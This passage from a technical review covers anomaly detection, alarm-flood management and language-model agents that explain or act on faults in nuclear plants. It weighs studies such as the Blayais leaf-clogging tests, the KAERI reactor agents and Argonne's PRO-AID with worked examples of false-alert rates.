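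Detection methods look weaker when tested on real events. The Blayais plant in south-western France draws its cooling water from an estuary, where decaying leaves can clog the filters and force a reactor to shut down. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) ran 29 detection methods on hourly readings from 1996 to 2021. The record contained 20 clogging events that had caused scrams, grouped in six clusters. A large majority of the methods found the two obvious clusters, but few found the isolated events.

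Many of the methods produced several of the same false alerts. Two coincided with planned shutdowns of one reactor, in July 2012 and July 2013, which explain the unusual readings. A third came in March 2007, after a high river flow and a very high tide, conditions that bring leaves to the filters. No scram followed, perhaps because staff stepped in first. If they did, the flag correctly indicated danger, although it counts as false in the scoring.

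The scoring credited flags raised up to three days before an event, but not flags raised after it. The study does not give the hours of warning or the number of false alerts per month, which a plant would need to know before relying on any of these methods. The researchers work at EDF, the utility that runs Blayais, and they state that EDF has put none of the 29 methods into operation.

Liu and colleagues tested their neural network on two years of data from five plant subsystems during trial production. It detected 78 to 83% of the abnormal time steps, compared with 50 to 58% for a traditional statistical model. Of the time steps it flagged, 83 to 85% were abnormal. For the power generation system, which records a reading every 30 seconds, these rates imply about 41 wrongly flagged readings a day, although consecutive ones might amount to only a few separate flags. Because the equipment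 was under heavy test loads, 6.5 to 14% of the time steps were abnormal, so a smaller share of the network's flags would be correct in a plant where faults are rare.

The best real example of detection delay comes from Yi and colleagues, who compared five models on data from a main pump that tripped while the reactor was at 85% power. All five detected the event, and four flagged it after the fault began and before the pump stopped. The abnormal period lasted 859 seconds, so the warning was at most about 14 minutes. That might be useful to a control-room crew but is far too short for a maintenance planner. The test also covered only one event on one pump, and the researchers had lengthened the time lags between some sensors to make it harder.

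### Bad sensors and spillover

The method can fail by raising false alerts, which at least show that something needs attention, or by missing faults without any warning. A bad sensor can cause both kinds of failure.

In a simple example, a pump has two bearings, A and B, that normally run at the same temperature. The kernel regression library holds three healthy states, with both bearings at 60°C, both at 62°C and both at 64°C. Both bearings are now at 60°C, but the sensor on A has drifted and reads 64°C. The current readings, 64°C and 60°C, are closest to the middle state and equally far from the other two, so the weighted average is 62°C for both bearings, whatever the bandwidth.

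The residual for A is then +2°C, only half the sensor's true error, and the residual for B is −2°C, although nothing is wrong with B or its sensor. Engineers call this spillover. If the threshold is 1.5°C, the software flags both bearings, and a mechanic may inspect B needlessly. If the threshold is 3°C, the software flags neither and misses the 4°C error in A's sensor.

The arithmetic would be the same if the sensor were working properly and bearing A really had reached 64°C. Telling the two cases apart requires another measurement, such as the temperature of the oil leaving the bearing. The method in the coolant pump patent compared several signals from a pair of pumps to distinguish a failing sensor from a failing pump. *On-line process monitoring during transient operations* describes a form of kernel regression that compensates for faulty inputs when it calculates the weights, and reports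 little spillover.

A faulty sensor can produce readings that look like an accident. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* tests for this by inserting readings from simulated accidents into data from a plant in normal operation. To pass, a diagnostic program has to detect that the other sensors' readings do not indicate an accident.

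### New operating states

Nuclear plants have mostly run at full power for months at a time, so their records contain far more data from that state than from any other. In *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, Yun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore expect current methods to work best in stable, full-power operation. Start-up, shutdown and load-following (raising and lowering power to match grid demand) are harder for these methods.

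Suppose a library contains only full-power data, with bearing temperatures from 58 to 64°C. The plant goes to half power and the bearing cools to 52°C, which is normal for that load. Kernel regression can't produce an estimate below 58°C, so the residual is at least 6°C in size and the software flags a healthy bearing. Many other sensors will probably trigger flags at the same time. An experienced analyst will recognise the pattern, as one presumably would have at Blayais during the planned shutdowns.

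The same gap in the data can hide a fault. If the bearing starts to fail at half power and warms from 52 to 60°C, its temperature becomes typical of the full-power readings in the library. The estimate will be close to 60°C and the residual close to zero, so the system won't raise a flag even though the bearing is 8°C too hot for its load.

Plants can reduce the noise by switching the flags off during a change of power, but this leaves the equipment unmonitored when its load is changing most. A better approach is to give the model information about the sequence of readings. Ahmed, Zio and Heo extended kernel regression in this way in *Fault Detection by Signal Reconstruction in Nuclear Power Plants*, to monitor equipment while conditions change. The amount of history included also matters. *Online and Offline Fault Detection and Diagnostics* found, using a simulated condenser, that short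 windows of data can cause false alarms around a transition.

The software can also check whether its estimate is reliable enough to use. Walker and colleagues, who worked with PSEG on models of the pumps that supply a plant's cooling water, measured how far new readings lay from the nearest training data. A display could use that distance to mark an estimate made at half power as outside the range of the training data. The mark would alert operators to a model failure they might otherwise miss, though it wouldn't show whether the bearing is healthy.

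### Retraining and maintenance

Engineers retrain a model to keep up with changes in the plant, but retraining can also teach it to treat a slowly failing machine as normal. For example, a bearing might warm by 0.1°C a day while a program retrains each week on the last 30 days of data and raises a flag at a residual of 5°C. The average training reading is about 15 days old when each new model starts work and 22 days old when the next one replaces it. The expected temperature therefore trails the real one by only 1.5 to 2.2°C, so the program raises no flag even after 200 days, when the bearing is 20°C hotter.

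A model trained once, on the healthy bearing, would have raised its flag on day 50. If the bearing started at 60°C and the alarm limit was 90°C, the fixed-limit alarm would still sound, but only after 300 days.

The Blayais study offers some evidence on whether models should update themselves. Of its 29 methods, 19 stayed fixed after initial training and 10 could update as new data arrived. The two groups had similar average scores, but the fixed methods were more consistent and had a clearly higher median. A method that updated itself had the best single score. This is weak evidence about absorbed drift, because clogging by leaves is a different problem from slow wear. For slow wear, it is safer to keep an old model running beside the new one and have an engineer compare their outputs before accepting the update.

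Failing to retrain a model after maintenance can also cause false flags. When mechanics fit a new bearing, realign a shaft or recalibrate a sensor, the old expected values may no longer apply. If a healthy new bearing runs 6°C warmer than the old one, the program will flag it continuously until someone retrains the model. This failure is easy to diagnose if the analyst at the monitoring centre knows about the maintenance.

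If the new bearing runs 4°C below the old expected value, no flag shows that the value is out of date. The program raises a flag only when the temperature is 5°C above that value, so a fault must now warm the new bearing by 9°C to trigger one. People are unlikely to report a machine for running cooler than expected, so the program may remain less sensitive to faults until it is next retrained.

### Stale data

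A monitoring program can also receive out-of-date data. Suppose the link between the station and the fleet monitoring centre fails, and the receiving software keeps repeating the last values. The readings remain consistent with each other because they did occur together, so the residuals stay small and the program continues to show a healthy pump until the link is restored.

If only one sensor freezes, the failure becomes noticeable as soon as conditions change. For example, when the pump's load rises, the other readings change with it and the frozen temperature reading no longer fits. If a plant runs at constant power for weeks, the failure may go unnoticed for a long time.

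The software can help detect stale or stuck readings by comparing each time stamp with the clock and by looking for values that repeat exactly, since a working sensor nearly always shows a little noise. Repeated values can be misleading, though, because many data historians save space by storing a new value only when the reading has changed by more than a set amount. A flat line in the database may therefore mean either a steady temperature or a dead sensor.

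Either check may fail if old data arrives with fresh time stamps and its noise intact. One of Blakely's disturbances replaced live readings with an earlier stretch, as an attacker might. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* examined a related case, in which false data imitated a scram. The method detected the false data once the reported power began to fall, but the start of the false data was much harder to detect unless the values jumped.

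### Faults absent from the training data

Most trend-flagging systems are trained only on data from healthy equipment, so in principle they can flag a fault that nobody has seen before, but only if the fault disturbs the relationships between the readings they have. A crack in a pump shaft may not change the bearing temperature until the shaft is close to breaking. If the plant measures only temperature, load and flow, the program will not flag the crack before then, whatever threshold is chosen.

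Even among faults that affect the readings, some are harder for a given method to detect. In the simulated part of their study, Yi and colleagues tested principal component analysis, a standard technique that describes normal operation by the main ways in which sensors vary together. It detected all the abnormal readings from a ruptured steam-generator tube, but only 61% of those from a steam-line break inside the containment building. Testing it only on the ruptured tube would have made it seem far more reliable than it was.

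The training data may also contain faults that nobody has labelled. At Blayais, the methods were trained on the first quarter of the record, which included two of the six clusters of clogging events. A model trained on such data can learn to treat the signs of a fault as normal. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the maintenance records and removing periods when the equipment was faulty from the training data, but they can only remove the faults they know about.

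Unfamiliar faults create a different problem when the software also suggests a cause. *Process Anomaly Detection for Sparsely Labeled Events in Nuclear Power Plants* notes that the vast majority of anomalies require some investigation, and some take a long time, so plants would like help with diagnosis. But a program trained to recognise five faults will classify a sixth as whichever of the five it most resembles, unless its designers included an "unknown" option. The engineer then receives a correct flag with the wrong cause attached, and may order the wrong repair.

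## False alerts, rare faults and the number of alarms a crew can handle

A trend-flagging program can avoid all of these failures and still raise mostly false alerts. Healthy machines vastly outnumber failing ones, so even a tiny error rate on healthy machines can produce more false alerts than real ones.

### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false flags

Suppose a monitoring centre runs 500 models, one per machine, and checks each machine once a day (the figures are invented). Each check of a healthy machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false alert. Twelve real faults develop in a year, and the program catches 90% of them.

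The centre makes 500 × 365 = 182,500 checks a year, so it can expect about 182 false alerts. It also gets about 11 correct flags (12 × 0.9 = 10.8).

precision = correct flags / all flags = 10.8 / (10.8 + 182.5) = 5.6%

A seller could truthfully say that the program is right on 99.9% of its checks, even though an analyst who investigates its flags will find a healthy machine about 94 times out of 100.

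Now suppose the centre adopts a stricter threshold that cuts the chance of a false alert to 1 in 10,000 but catches only 70% of faults.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a year | 182 | 18 |
| Real faults caught, out of 12 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| Real faults missed | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Precision | 6% | 32% |

With the stricter threshold, nearly one flag in three is real, but the program misses three times as many faults. If a false alert takes an hour to investigate, the change saves 164 hours a year and misses 2.4 more faults, or about 68 hours saved for each extra fault missed. That makes it a poor choice for a feedwater pump whose failure would force a power reduction, but it may be a good one for a fan with a spare, so there is little reason to use the same threshold for all 500 machines.

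Checking a false alert takes attention that a control room crew may need for something else, so analyst hours don't fully measure the harm. The NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems*, a review of research and guidance from 2000, treats the alarm system and the operator as two monitors, one behind the other. Designers have often set the alarm system to miss as little as possible, which produces more false alarms and lowers operators' confidence in it. The best threshold for the software alone may therefore be a poor one for the software and the crew together.

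The number of false alerts also depends on how often the program runs the test. If the 500 models used the sequential test described earlier and started a new test every ten minutes, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alert, they would raise about 72 false alerts a day instead of one every two days.

To reduce false alerts and missed faults together, the program needs better evidence, such as a second measurement or a longer run of readings.

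### One disturbance, many flags

False alerts can arrive in clusters, which the yearly total doesn't show. Suppose a heat wave warms the river beyond anything in the training data, and 60 of the 500 models depend on the temperature of the cooling water. All 60 may raise a flag on the same morning. Three such mornings would account for almost all of the year's false alerts. The analysts would have far more flags than they could check on those three days and very few during the rest of the year. If a pump began to fail on one of those days, they would have to find its flag among 60 false ones.

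Shared causes also weaken the safeguard of requiring two models to agree. If their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag the same healthy machine about once in a million checks. But if one in ten of the first model's false alerts has a cause that also triggers a false alert from the second, such as drift in a shared sensor, the rate is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

People can make a similar mistake. In laboratory studies that the NRC cites, students knew that an alarm had a 50% chance of being valid, yet they grew more confident in it as more alarms around it lit up. This is weak evidence about operators, because students have no plant knowledge. Still, a cluster of flags from one bad sensor could easily look like confirmation.

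A real fault can also raise several flags. If each of the 10.8 detected faults raised five flags, precision calculated from flags would be 23%, even though the program had found no more faults. Anyone comparing two products needs to know whether each seller counted flags or faults.

### What counts as an alarm, and how many are too many

Process companies, such as refineries and chemical plants, had too many alarms long before they were offered AI. Their approach to managing alarms comes largely from three documents. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, was first published in 1999 and is now in its fourth edition, issued in November 2024 (EEMUA, 2024). ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA), the international standard was adapted from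 the American one and then became the starting point for the 2016 American revision. Agreement between the two standards is therefore not independent confirmation.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 to define an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. Power Magazine turns this into a rule that designers should not create an alarm if the operator has nothing to do. They can instead log a signal that has some diagnostic value, or make it an "alert" in the narrow sense of a notice that staff can ignore without harm to the plant.

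By this rule, the flag on the pump bearing was not an alarm when it arrived on Thursday, because nobody in the control room had to do anything for weeks. By Saturday night, with perhaps 18 hours left, the same trend required a timely response, though the alarm tile was still dark. A plant that sends flags to its operators needs a way to decide when a flag has become an alarm, such as comparing the time remaining with the time the crew needs to respond.

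The control-system suppliers ABB and Emerson and the magazine Chemical Engineering have summarised the benchmark rates, which apply to one operator.

| Measure | Benchmark | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average in steady operation | Under 1 alarm in 10 minutes (144 a day) | ABB, from EEMUA 191 |
| Most an operator can manage in the long run | 12 an hour (288 a day) | Chemical Engineering, from all three documents |
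| Rate that calls for corrective action | Over 18 an hour (432 a day) | Emerson |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Under 10 alarms | ABB, from EEMUA 191 |
| Alarm flood | Begins above 10 alarms in 10 minutes, ends below 5 in 10 minutes | IChemE, from EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1%; corrective action above 5% | Emerson |

These summaries don't quite agree. Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage, but Emerson's table gives it as the target. A plant that "meets the target" may therefore have twice the rate that ABB takes from EEMUA 191.

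The numbers are also less certain than they look. Chemical Engineering says they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. Another article in the magazine says an operator may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple. Reising and Montgomery (2005) found that only about a third of 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants met the EEMUA rate for normal operation.

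### How far the benchmarks fit a nuclear control room

Campbell Brown (1997), in *Synopsis*, described an international survey of nuclear plants presented at a meeting of engineers on alarm floods. The typical target was an average of 24 alarms a day, with a peak of no more than six a minute. In practice, plants in their early life had about 500 a day, and floods reached 600 a minute.

The nuclear target for an ordinary day is thus a sixth of the EEMUA rate, but the peak target would allow 60 alarms in ten minutes, six times the process industry's threshold for an alarm flood. The designers evidently wanted few alarms in normal operation but accepted many during a disturbance. The NRC similarly aims for few or no lit alarms at full power, which engineers call a dark board.

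In 1997, the control system at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England, produced about 730 alarms a day that called for the operators' attention and another 5,970 that only gave information, according to Campbell Brown. In one month, 70 of the roughly 11,000 alarm points generated half of the alarms that called for attention. Alarm activity followed a daily and weekly pattern, which showed that routine maintenance caused much of it. The figures are almost 30 years old and are a poor guide to Sizewell B today, but they suggest that repairing or resetting a few points can reduce alarms more than an elaborate filter can.

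Even if two reactor operators had split those 730 alarms evenly, each would have received 365 a day, more than the 288 that a process operator can supposedly manage. The work is rarely divided so evenly, because an audible alarm interrupts everyone in the room.

The flood threshold transfers less well. After a scram, the protection system has already acted and the crew is following an emergency procedure, so nobody tries to answer each alarm in turn. Bye notes that operators often read alarms as a pattern that shows the state of the plant. A hundred alarms in a familiar pattern may therefore take less attention than five unfamiliar ones.

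For these reasons, the NRC found no basis for a fixed limit and concluded that the burden depends on how fast the alarms arrive, whether they form a familiar pattern, how predictable they are and what else the operators are doing. One study it cites found that operators preferred no more than 15 messages a minute on a screen, which is 15 times the process industry's flood threshold, and that they missed more messages above 15 a minute.

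### Remedies and what they can hide

The NRC distinguishes filtering, which removes an alarm completely, from suppression, which keeps it off the main display but lets operators call it up. Its guidelines, drafted for an earlier revision of NUREG-0700, allow filtering only for alarms that have no operational significance at the time, such as low pressure at a pump whose system is out of service.

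The distinction between suppressing an alarm and deleting it matters less when the crew is busy. Operators training on a new alarm system told researchers that they sometimes had no time to look at the lower-priority messages waiting behind the displayed ones. A suppressed alarm may therefore go unseen during the few minutes when it matters.

Priority coding keeps all the alarms and ranks them, usually by urgency and threat to safety. In the French N4 control rooms, a red alarm means the crew must act within 5 to 15 minutes, and a yellow alarm means it has longer. Automatic systems take any action needed within 5 minutes. A fixed ranking can make a normally minor alarm easy to miss when it becomes important. For example, a low level in a reserve tank hardly matters until the main tank leaks.

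Grouping replaces several alarms with one. Sizewell B has four redundant sets of protection equipment, and its engineers found they could cut 696 alarms to 233 by giving each cause a single alarm, according to Campbell Brown. But if a fault in one set has already lit a shared alarm, a fault in a second set may not change the display unless the designers make the alarm flash again. Grouping had little support among Sizewell's operators.

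Suppression by plant state removes alarms that are normal under present conditions, such as a low-flow alarm in a system the crew has shut down. It depends on correct information about that state. At Three Mile Island, the signal behind the valve light led the crew to believe that the relief valve was shut. A suppression rule that used the same signal could have hidden alarms that pointed to the leak.

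Some systems suppress the alarms that always follow a known event. In one EPRI study that the NRC cites, suppressing the usual alarms after a trip roughly halved the number of unusual ones that operators missed, compared with a typical tile display. One operator objected because the timing of the usual alarms helped him follow what was happening. A more refined system at Halden stores the curve that each measurement should follow after the event, and suppresses the alarm only while the measurement stays close to it. Trend flags use the same comparison to add alarms.

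A delay makes the system wait before it sounds an alarm, so that a brief electrical spike doesn't set it off. A deadband keeps an alarm from clearing until the value has moved well back inside its limit, so that a value hovering at the limit doesn't set off the alarm repeatedly. Both can reduce warning time or hide a short event. Sizewell's engineers used a 30-second filter on their alarm log to measure how many alarms were unstable. A 30-second delay on live alarms would be very long, given that the reactor at Three Mile Island scrammed eight seconds after the first pump stopped.

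Shelving temporarily silences a troublesome alarm. Campbell Brown describes an automatic version at Drax, a British power station. If an alarm sounded ten times in five minutes, the software shelved it for 20 minutes and showed it in another colour. If the alarm then began repeating like this again, the software doubled the period, up to a maximum of 640 minutes. A loose contact can cause repeated alarms, but so can a valve that really is opening and closing. At the maximum, a new shift could take over with the alarm already shelved and not hear it for more than ten hours.

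First-out display marks the alarm that came first in a group, without removing the others, to help the crew find out what started a trip. The first alarm doesn't necessarily indicate the cause, though. The temperature of a slowly failing bearing may stay below a generous limit while the flow it disturbs crosses a much tighter one.

Under any of these schemes, crews have trouble noticing a second fault that develops while they are dealing with the first. The NRC describes a simulator study at Halden in which filtering removed about half of the alarms but had little effect on the crews' performance. Crews detected 81% of the events that came early in a scenario and far fewer of those that came late, with or without the filter. Crews did better with a Mitsubishi system that used colour to downgrade less important alarms, finding the second fault sooner in three of four scenarios. The two systems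 differed in so many ways that the reason is unclear.

### Does AI reduce the alarm load?

An AI filter removes alarms, while a trend-flagging system adds its own flags to the plant's existing alarms. The claim that AI reduces the alarm load therefore applies only to filters.

Trend flags can prevent some alarms, because a mechanic who replaces a bearing in time prevents its high-temperature alarm. In the invented case, that might be 11 alarms a year, while Sizewell B's operators would have received about 266,000 a year at the 1997 rate. Preventing one pump failure may also prevent a reactor trip and the flood of alarms that follows, which is a stronger argument for the flags. But that benefit comes from better maintenance, and the plant gets it even if the flags never reach the control room.

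If the flags do go to the crew, their number depends on how the engineers set the tests. About 190 a year would hardly be noticeable, but at 72 a day, the false flags alone would be three times the nuclear target for all alarms. Each flag would probably take longer to handle than an ordinary alarm, because the crew would often have no written response and no gauge showing the expected value. False flags also make people slower or less willing to respond to later ones.

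The NRC calls generating new alarms a paradox, because a new alarm can alert operators to something they would have missed while adding to the overload that made them miss it. Operators did value one kind of added notice, which told them that an automatic safety action had not happened when it should have. Unlike most trend flags, such notices are rare, concern the present state of the plant and are easy to check on other instruments.

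Filters have reduced alarms by widely varying amounts. According to Campbell Brown, Sizewell B had 730 alarms a day, compared with an estimated 6,500 or so without its plant-state rules, grouping and shelving. At BP's Grangemouth refinery, software that switched alarms on and off as the plant's state changed removed 18% of the alarms in one trip and 23.5% in another. The company that sold the software reported a much larger reduction, from 176 alarms to 14, for a fired heater during a trip, but it chose that example itself.

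These reductions came from rules that engineers wrote, so they are not evidence that machine learning can reduce alarms. Nuclearn's chief executive, Brad Fox, calls alarm fatigue one of the industry's biggest risks and says Equipment AI addresses it, but the announcement gives no alarm counts from before and after its use. As described, the product helps an engineer judge an alarm that has already arrived, which could save a good deal of time without reducing the number of alarms.

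Older forms of AI rarely got beyond the laboratory. A review of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules), presented at the 1997 meeting, found none in operational use for handling alerts. EPRI says in an undated report that very few of the many alarm-processing schemes for nuclear plants had reached operating US reactors, partly because utilities were reluctant to commit the necessary time and money.

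Bye suggests that a language model might help filter alarms during a disturbance, to supplement the operators' own analysis. The main danger is that it would remove an important alarm. If 20 alarms in a flood matter, and the filter keeps each with a probability of 99% and makes independent errors, the chance that it loses at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Engineers can work out from a written rule which alarms it will remove, but they can only test a learned filter on examples, which are scarcest for the unusual combinations of faults in which a lost alarm would do most harm.

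Leaving the original alarms on the panel, as Bye's suggestion implies, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a busy crew may look only at the shorter list. The NRC's guidelines also recommend that operators be able to see the inputs to any processing, and they warn against methods so complex that operators can't judge whether the result is valid. A language model would have difficulty avoiding that second problem.

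Even a safe and accurate filter might not help the crew much. In *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), O'Hara, Brown and colleagues cut the alarms to about half and then a quarter of the original number. Nuclear operators liked the larger cut best, but their measured performance hardly changed. To show that an AI filter makes a control room safer, a seller would therefore have to measure whether crews find faults sooner and miss fewer of them, as well as how many alarms the filter removes.

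## Language-model agents that watch plant data and explain faults

A trend flag on a pump bearing might show that the temperature is 6°C above its expected value, but it doesn't give the cause or the procedure that applies. Several research groups are trying to supply both with a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Their tests so far have used simulators and experimental test loops, not power reactors.

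### What the language model does with a flag

A language model can draw on the plant's documents to interpret a flag. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the flag the same way and copies the passages with the closest numbers into the prompt, the text that the model continues. For the bearing, these passages might include the work order for the last oil change and a condition report about a blocked filter.

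The model can use this material to write a ranked list of causes and explain the ranking. It might put poor lubrication above a drifting sensor because the pump's vibration has risen too. An engineer can then ask how to tell the two apart, and the model might suggest an oil sample or a handheld thermometer.

A monitoring agent starts a conversation with operators without being asked, but its language model runs only when a program sends it a prompt. Other software therefore has to read the sensors, find something abnormal and call the model. If that software misses a fault, it doesn't call the model, so the model's knowledge of pumps doesn't help.

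The agent also receives the detector's false alerts. If it had to name a cause for every flag, it would explain 182 nonexistent faults a year at the hypothetical monitoring centre with 500 machines, so it must be able to answer that nothing is wrong.

### The KAERI agents

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) began with an agent that waited for commands. In *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to documents and control functions on a reactor simulator. In one experiment, the agent had to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and so slows the chain reaction. In the other, it had to write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual.

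The next version could start by itself. Han, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection*, wanted one team to be able to supervise several small reactors. Their agent works in four steps:

1. A separate program reads the simulator's signals. It sends an alert if control rod C is at 70 steps or lower, or if neutron power reaches 100%.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, writes a summary of the problem and a plan, with a reason for each action.
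3. The operator replies in ordinary language, and the model classifies the reply as an approval, a refusal or a question.
4. After an approval, the agent moves the rod or changes the power setting.

The researchers created each condition by hand, lowering rod C to 69 steps in one scenario and raising neutron power to 102% in the other. They ran each scenario ten times and counted all 20 runs as successes. A run succeeded if the alert appeared and the agent reported it, waited for approval, carried out the plan and closed the incident. The model didn't have to find a hidden cause, so the perfect score doesn't measure its ability to diagnose faults.

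The 20 runs are also limited evidence that the agent will always wait for approval. Even if they were independent, observing no violations would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 14%.

The agent needs the operator's approval to carry out a plan that begins with an alert, but it carries out plans that begin with the operator's own command without asking, so a misunderstood command could take effect unchecked. The paper's introduction describes the agent as rereading the signals after it acts, but according to the limitations section, the prototype has no stage that does this. The prototype can also delay or miss a new alert while it deals with an earlier one, which would be a serious weakness in an alarm flood.

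Software that moves a control rod after a person approves is at Level 3 (operation by consent) on the NUREG-0700 scale and is no longer advisory. A plant could keep the agent advisory by using only its alert, summary and plan.

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, gave the agents a much longer task. After a reactor trip, the agents had to restart the simulated reactor and connect its turbine to the grid, which took 66 actions. One design used a single GPT-4o agent. The other divided the work among a planner, a leader that approved or rejected the plans, and an executor. The researchers ran each design 100 times and reported completion rates of 66.12% for the single agent and 78.46% for the team.

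They define the rate as the percentage of successful scenario completions, but 100 runs can't produce 66.12%, so the figure may be an average of something else, such as the share of steps completed. If it does refer to whole runs, the gap between the designs is only about two standard errors and could be partly due to chance. An agent that seemed very reliable on each action could also easily complete only two runs in three. If a run takes 66 independent actions and the agent gets each one right 99.4% of the time, its chance of completing the run is 0.994⁶⁶, or 67%.

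The single-agent and team designs failed in different ways. As the single agent's conversation grew, it lost limits it had retrieved earlier from the procedures. In the team, the leader stopped faulty plans, but the planner sometimes used up its attempts without producing an acceptable one, and the run stalled. A stall is usually safer than a wrong action, as long as someone notices it in time.

*Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes another KAERI prototype. Before executing each step, the agent checks that the equipment is available and that the step is safe. The safety check applies fixed rules, such as a limit on core temperature, and then uses a language model to judge risks that the rules don't cover. If a step fails either check, the agent looks in the manuals for a replacement, which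 must also pass both checks.

If the manuals contain nothing relevant, a language model writes the replacement step itself. The agent therefore depends most on the model's judgement when there is no written procedure to check it against. The researchers tested the agent on three constructed cases, one that passed both checks and two that each failed a different check. The agent responded as intended in all three, but the researchers did not report how often unsafe steps get through.

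### AROMA-GPT and the Texas A&M test loop

Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes AROMA-GPT, a language-model agent intended to supervise and control advanced reactors safely. Its developer, Ndum, had earlier connected AI agents to programs that simulate radiation and heat flow. The description includes no measured results, so it doesn't show how well the agent can diagnose faults. If AROMA-GPT does control a reactor, its role is more than advisory.

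*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, describes the method more clearly. The test loop has sensors for temperature, pressure, flow and electrical power. A digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the equipment, predicts what these sensors should read. Software puts the measurements and predictions into one prompt, and GPT-4o compares them and advises on starting up the loop.

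The paper concludes that this can improve operators' decisions. A sensible answer from GPT-4o is necessary to support that conclusion but not enough to establish it, which would require comparing operators working with and without the advice.

### PRO-AID, with a language model as narrator

At Argonne, a program called PRO-AID finds faults and a language model explains them. PRO-AID uses equations that hold when the equipment and its sensors are working properly. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat one stream loses should match the heat the other gains. The difference between the two sides of an equation is called a residual, and each known fault moves a particular set of residuals away from zero. PRO-AID identifies the fault by matching the residuals that have moved to the set listed for each fault.

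Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) tested a language model combined with the diagnostic tool PRO-AID on data from a real loop that purifies liquid sodium (*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*). Staff at the facility added 10°C to the reading from one thermocouple at a heat exchanger's outlet. About a minute later, five residuals had moved far enough from zero to rule out noise, and PRO-AID traced the pattern to that thermocouple.

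Another program, which the researchers call a symbolic engine, stores the connections between faults, residuals and sensors. It also selects what goes into GPT-4's prompt, which was essential because the prompt could hold only about 12 pages of text. An operator can ask GPT-4 for the diagnosis, ask about one sensor's data or ask a question in their own words.

GPT-4 named the right thermocouple and listed the sensors behind each residual. When asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 correctly explained that they would have disturbed different residuals. The paper prints four sample answers but doesn't score a larger set or test whether the explanations help operators. The fault was a sudden jump in one sensor, which is easier to detect than a slow drift.

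### Does narration eliminate fabricated content?

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible statements with no basis in fact. Argonne compared the system to having a seasoned expert at one's side in *Smart Diagnostics* (2024), its press release on the PRO-AID work. Argonne also claimed in the release, as quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, that the symbolic engine's constraints on the model act "to eliminate hallucinations". Dave and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, warning that developers must constrain the model to keep it from spreading inaccurate information.

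The constraints should reduce fabrication, because GPT-4 receives the diagnosis and the reasons for it instead of generating them. But GPT-4 still writes the explanation, which can still be flawed. In one printed answer about a healthy thermocouple, GPT-4 wrote that the sensor's average was rising and its readings were becoming less consistent, then concluded that it was operating normally. The conclusion was correct, but the evidence could equally have supported the opposite one. For this answer, GPT-4 also had to interpret the sensor's statistics itself instead of putting PRO-AID's diagnosis into words.

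A language model can also faithfully explain a wrong diagnosis. In an invented example, two flow meters sit one after the other on a pipe leading to a heater. Software can also calculate the flow from the heater's power and the rise in water temperature. Meter 1 reads 10 kg/s, while meter 2 and the heat calculation both give 9 kg/s. The table shows the pattern each possible cause would produce.

| Cause | Meters 1 and 2 | Meter 1 and heat calculation | Meter 2 and heat calculation |
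|---|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 is wrong | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Meter 2 is wrong | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Heater power reading is wrong | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Water leaks out between the meters | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

A leak between the meters produces the same pattern as a fault in meter 1. If the engineers left leaks off the list of possible faults, the diagnostic program will attribute the pattern to the meter. The language model will then explain that meter 1 differs from two independent measurements that match each other. This is true, and it would persuade most readers that the meter is faulty even though the pipe is leaking.

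PRO-AID's list includes faults in equipment as well as in sensors, and a longer list makes such mistakes less likely, but no list covers every fault. The symbolic engine keeps the explanation consistent with PRO-AID's result but can't show that the result is right.

The narrator design is still the better choice for faults that engineers can describe in advance. PRO-AID's equations always give the same diagnosis for the same readings, and an engineer can check each step. But someone has to build and maintain the equations, and the plant needs enough sensors to use them.

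A language model that makes the diagnosis itself can suggest a cause that nobody listed, or find an old work order showing that mechanics once repaired a leak between the two meters. But engineers can't derive its answers from the readings and have to judge it by testing it on many examples, so it's best to treat its suggestions as causes to investigate.

Some systems combine the designs. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) uses a nuclear example to describe a system that sends some questions to diagnostic software and answers others by adding plant information to the model's prompt. The display should show which method produced each answer, because both kinds of answer will appear in the same confident prose.

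### NuHF-Claw and the operator's workload

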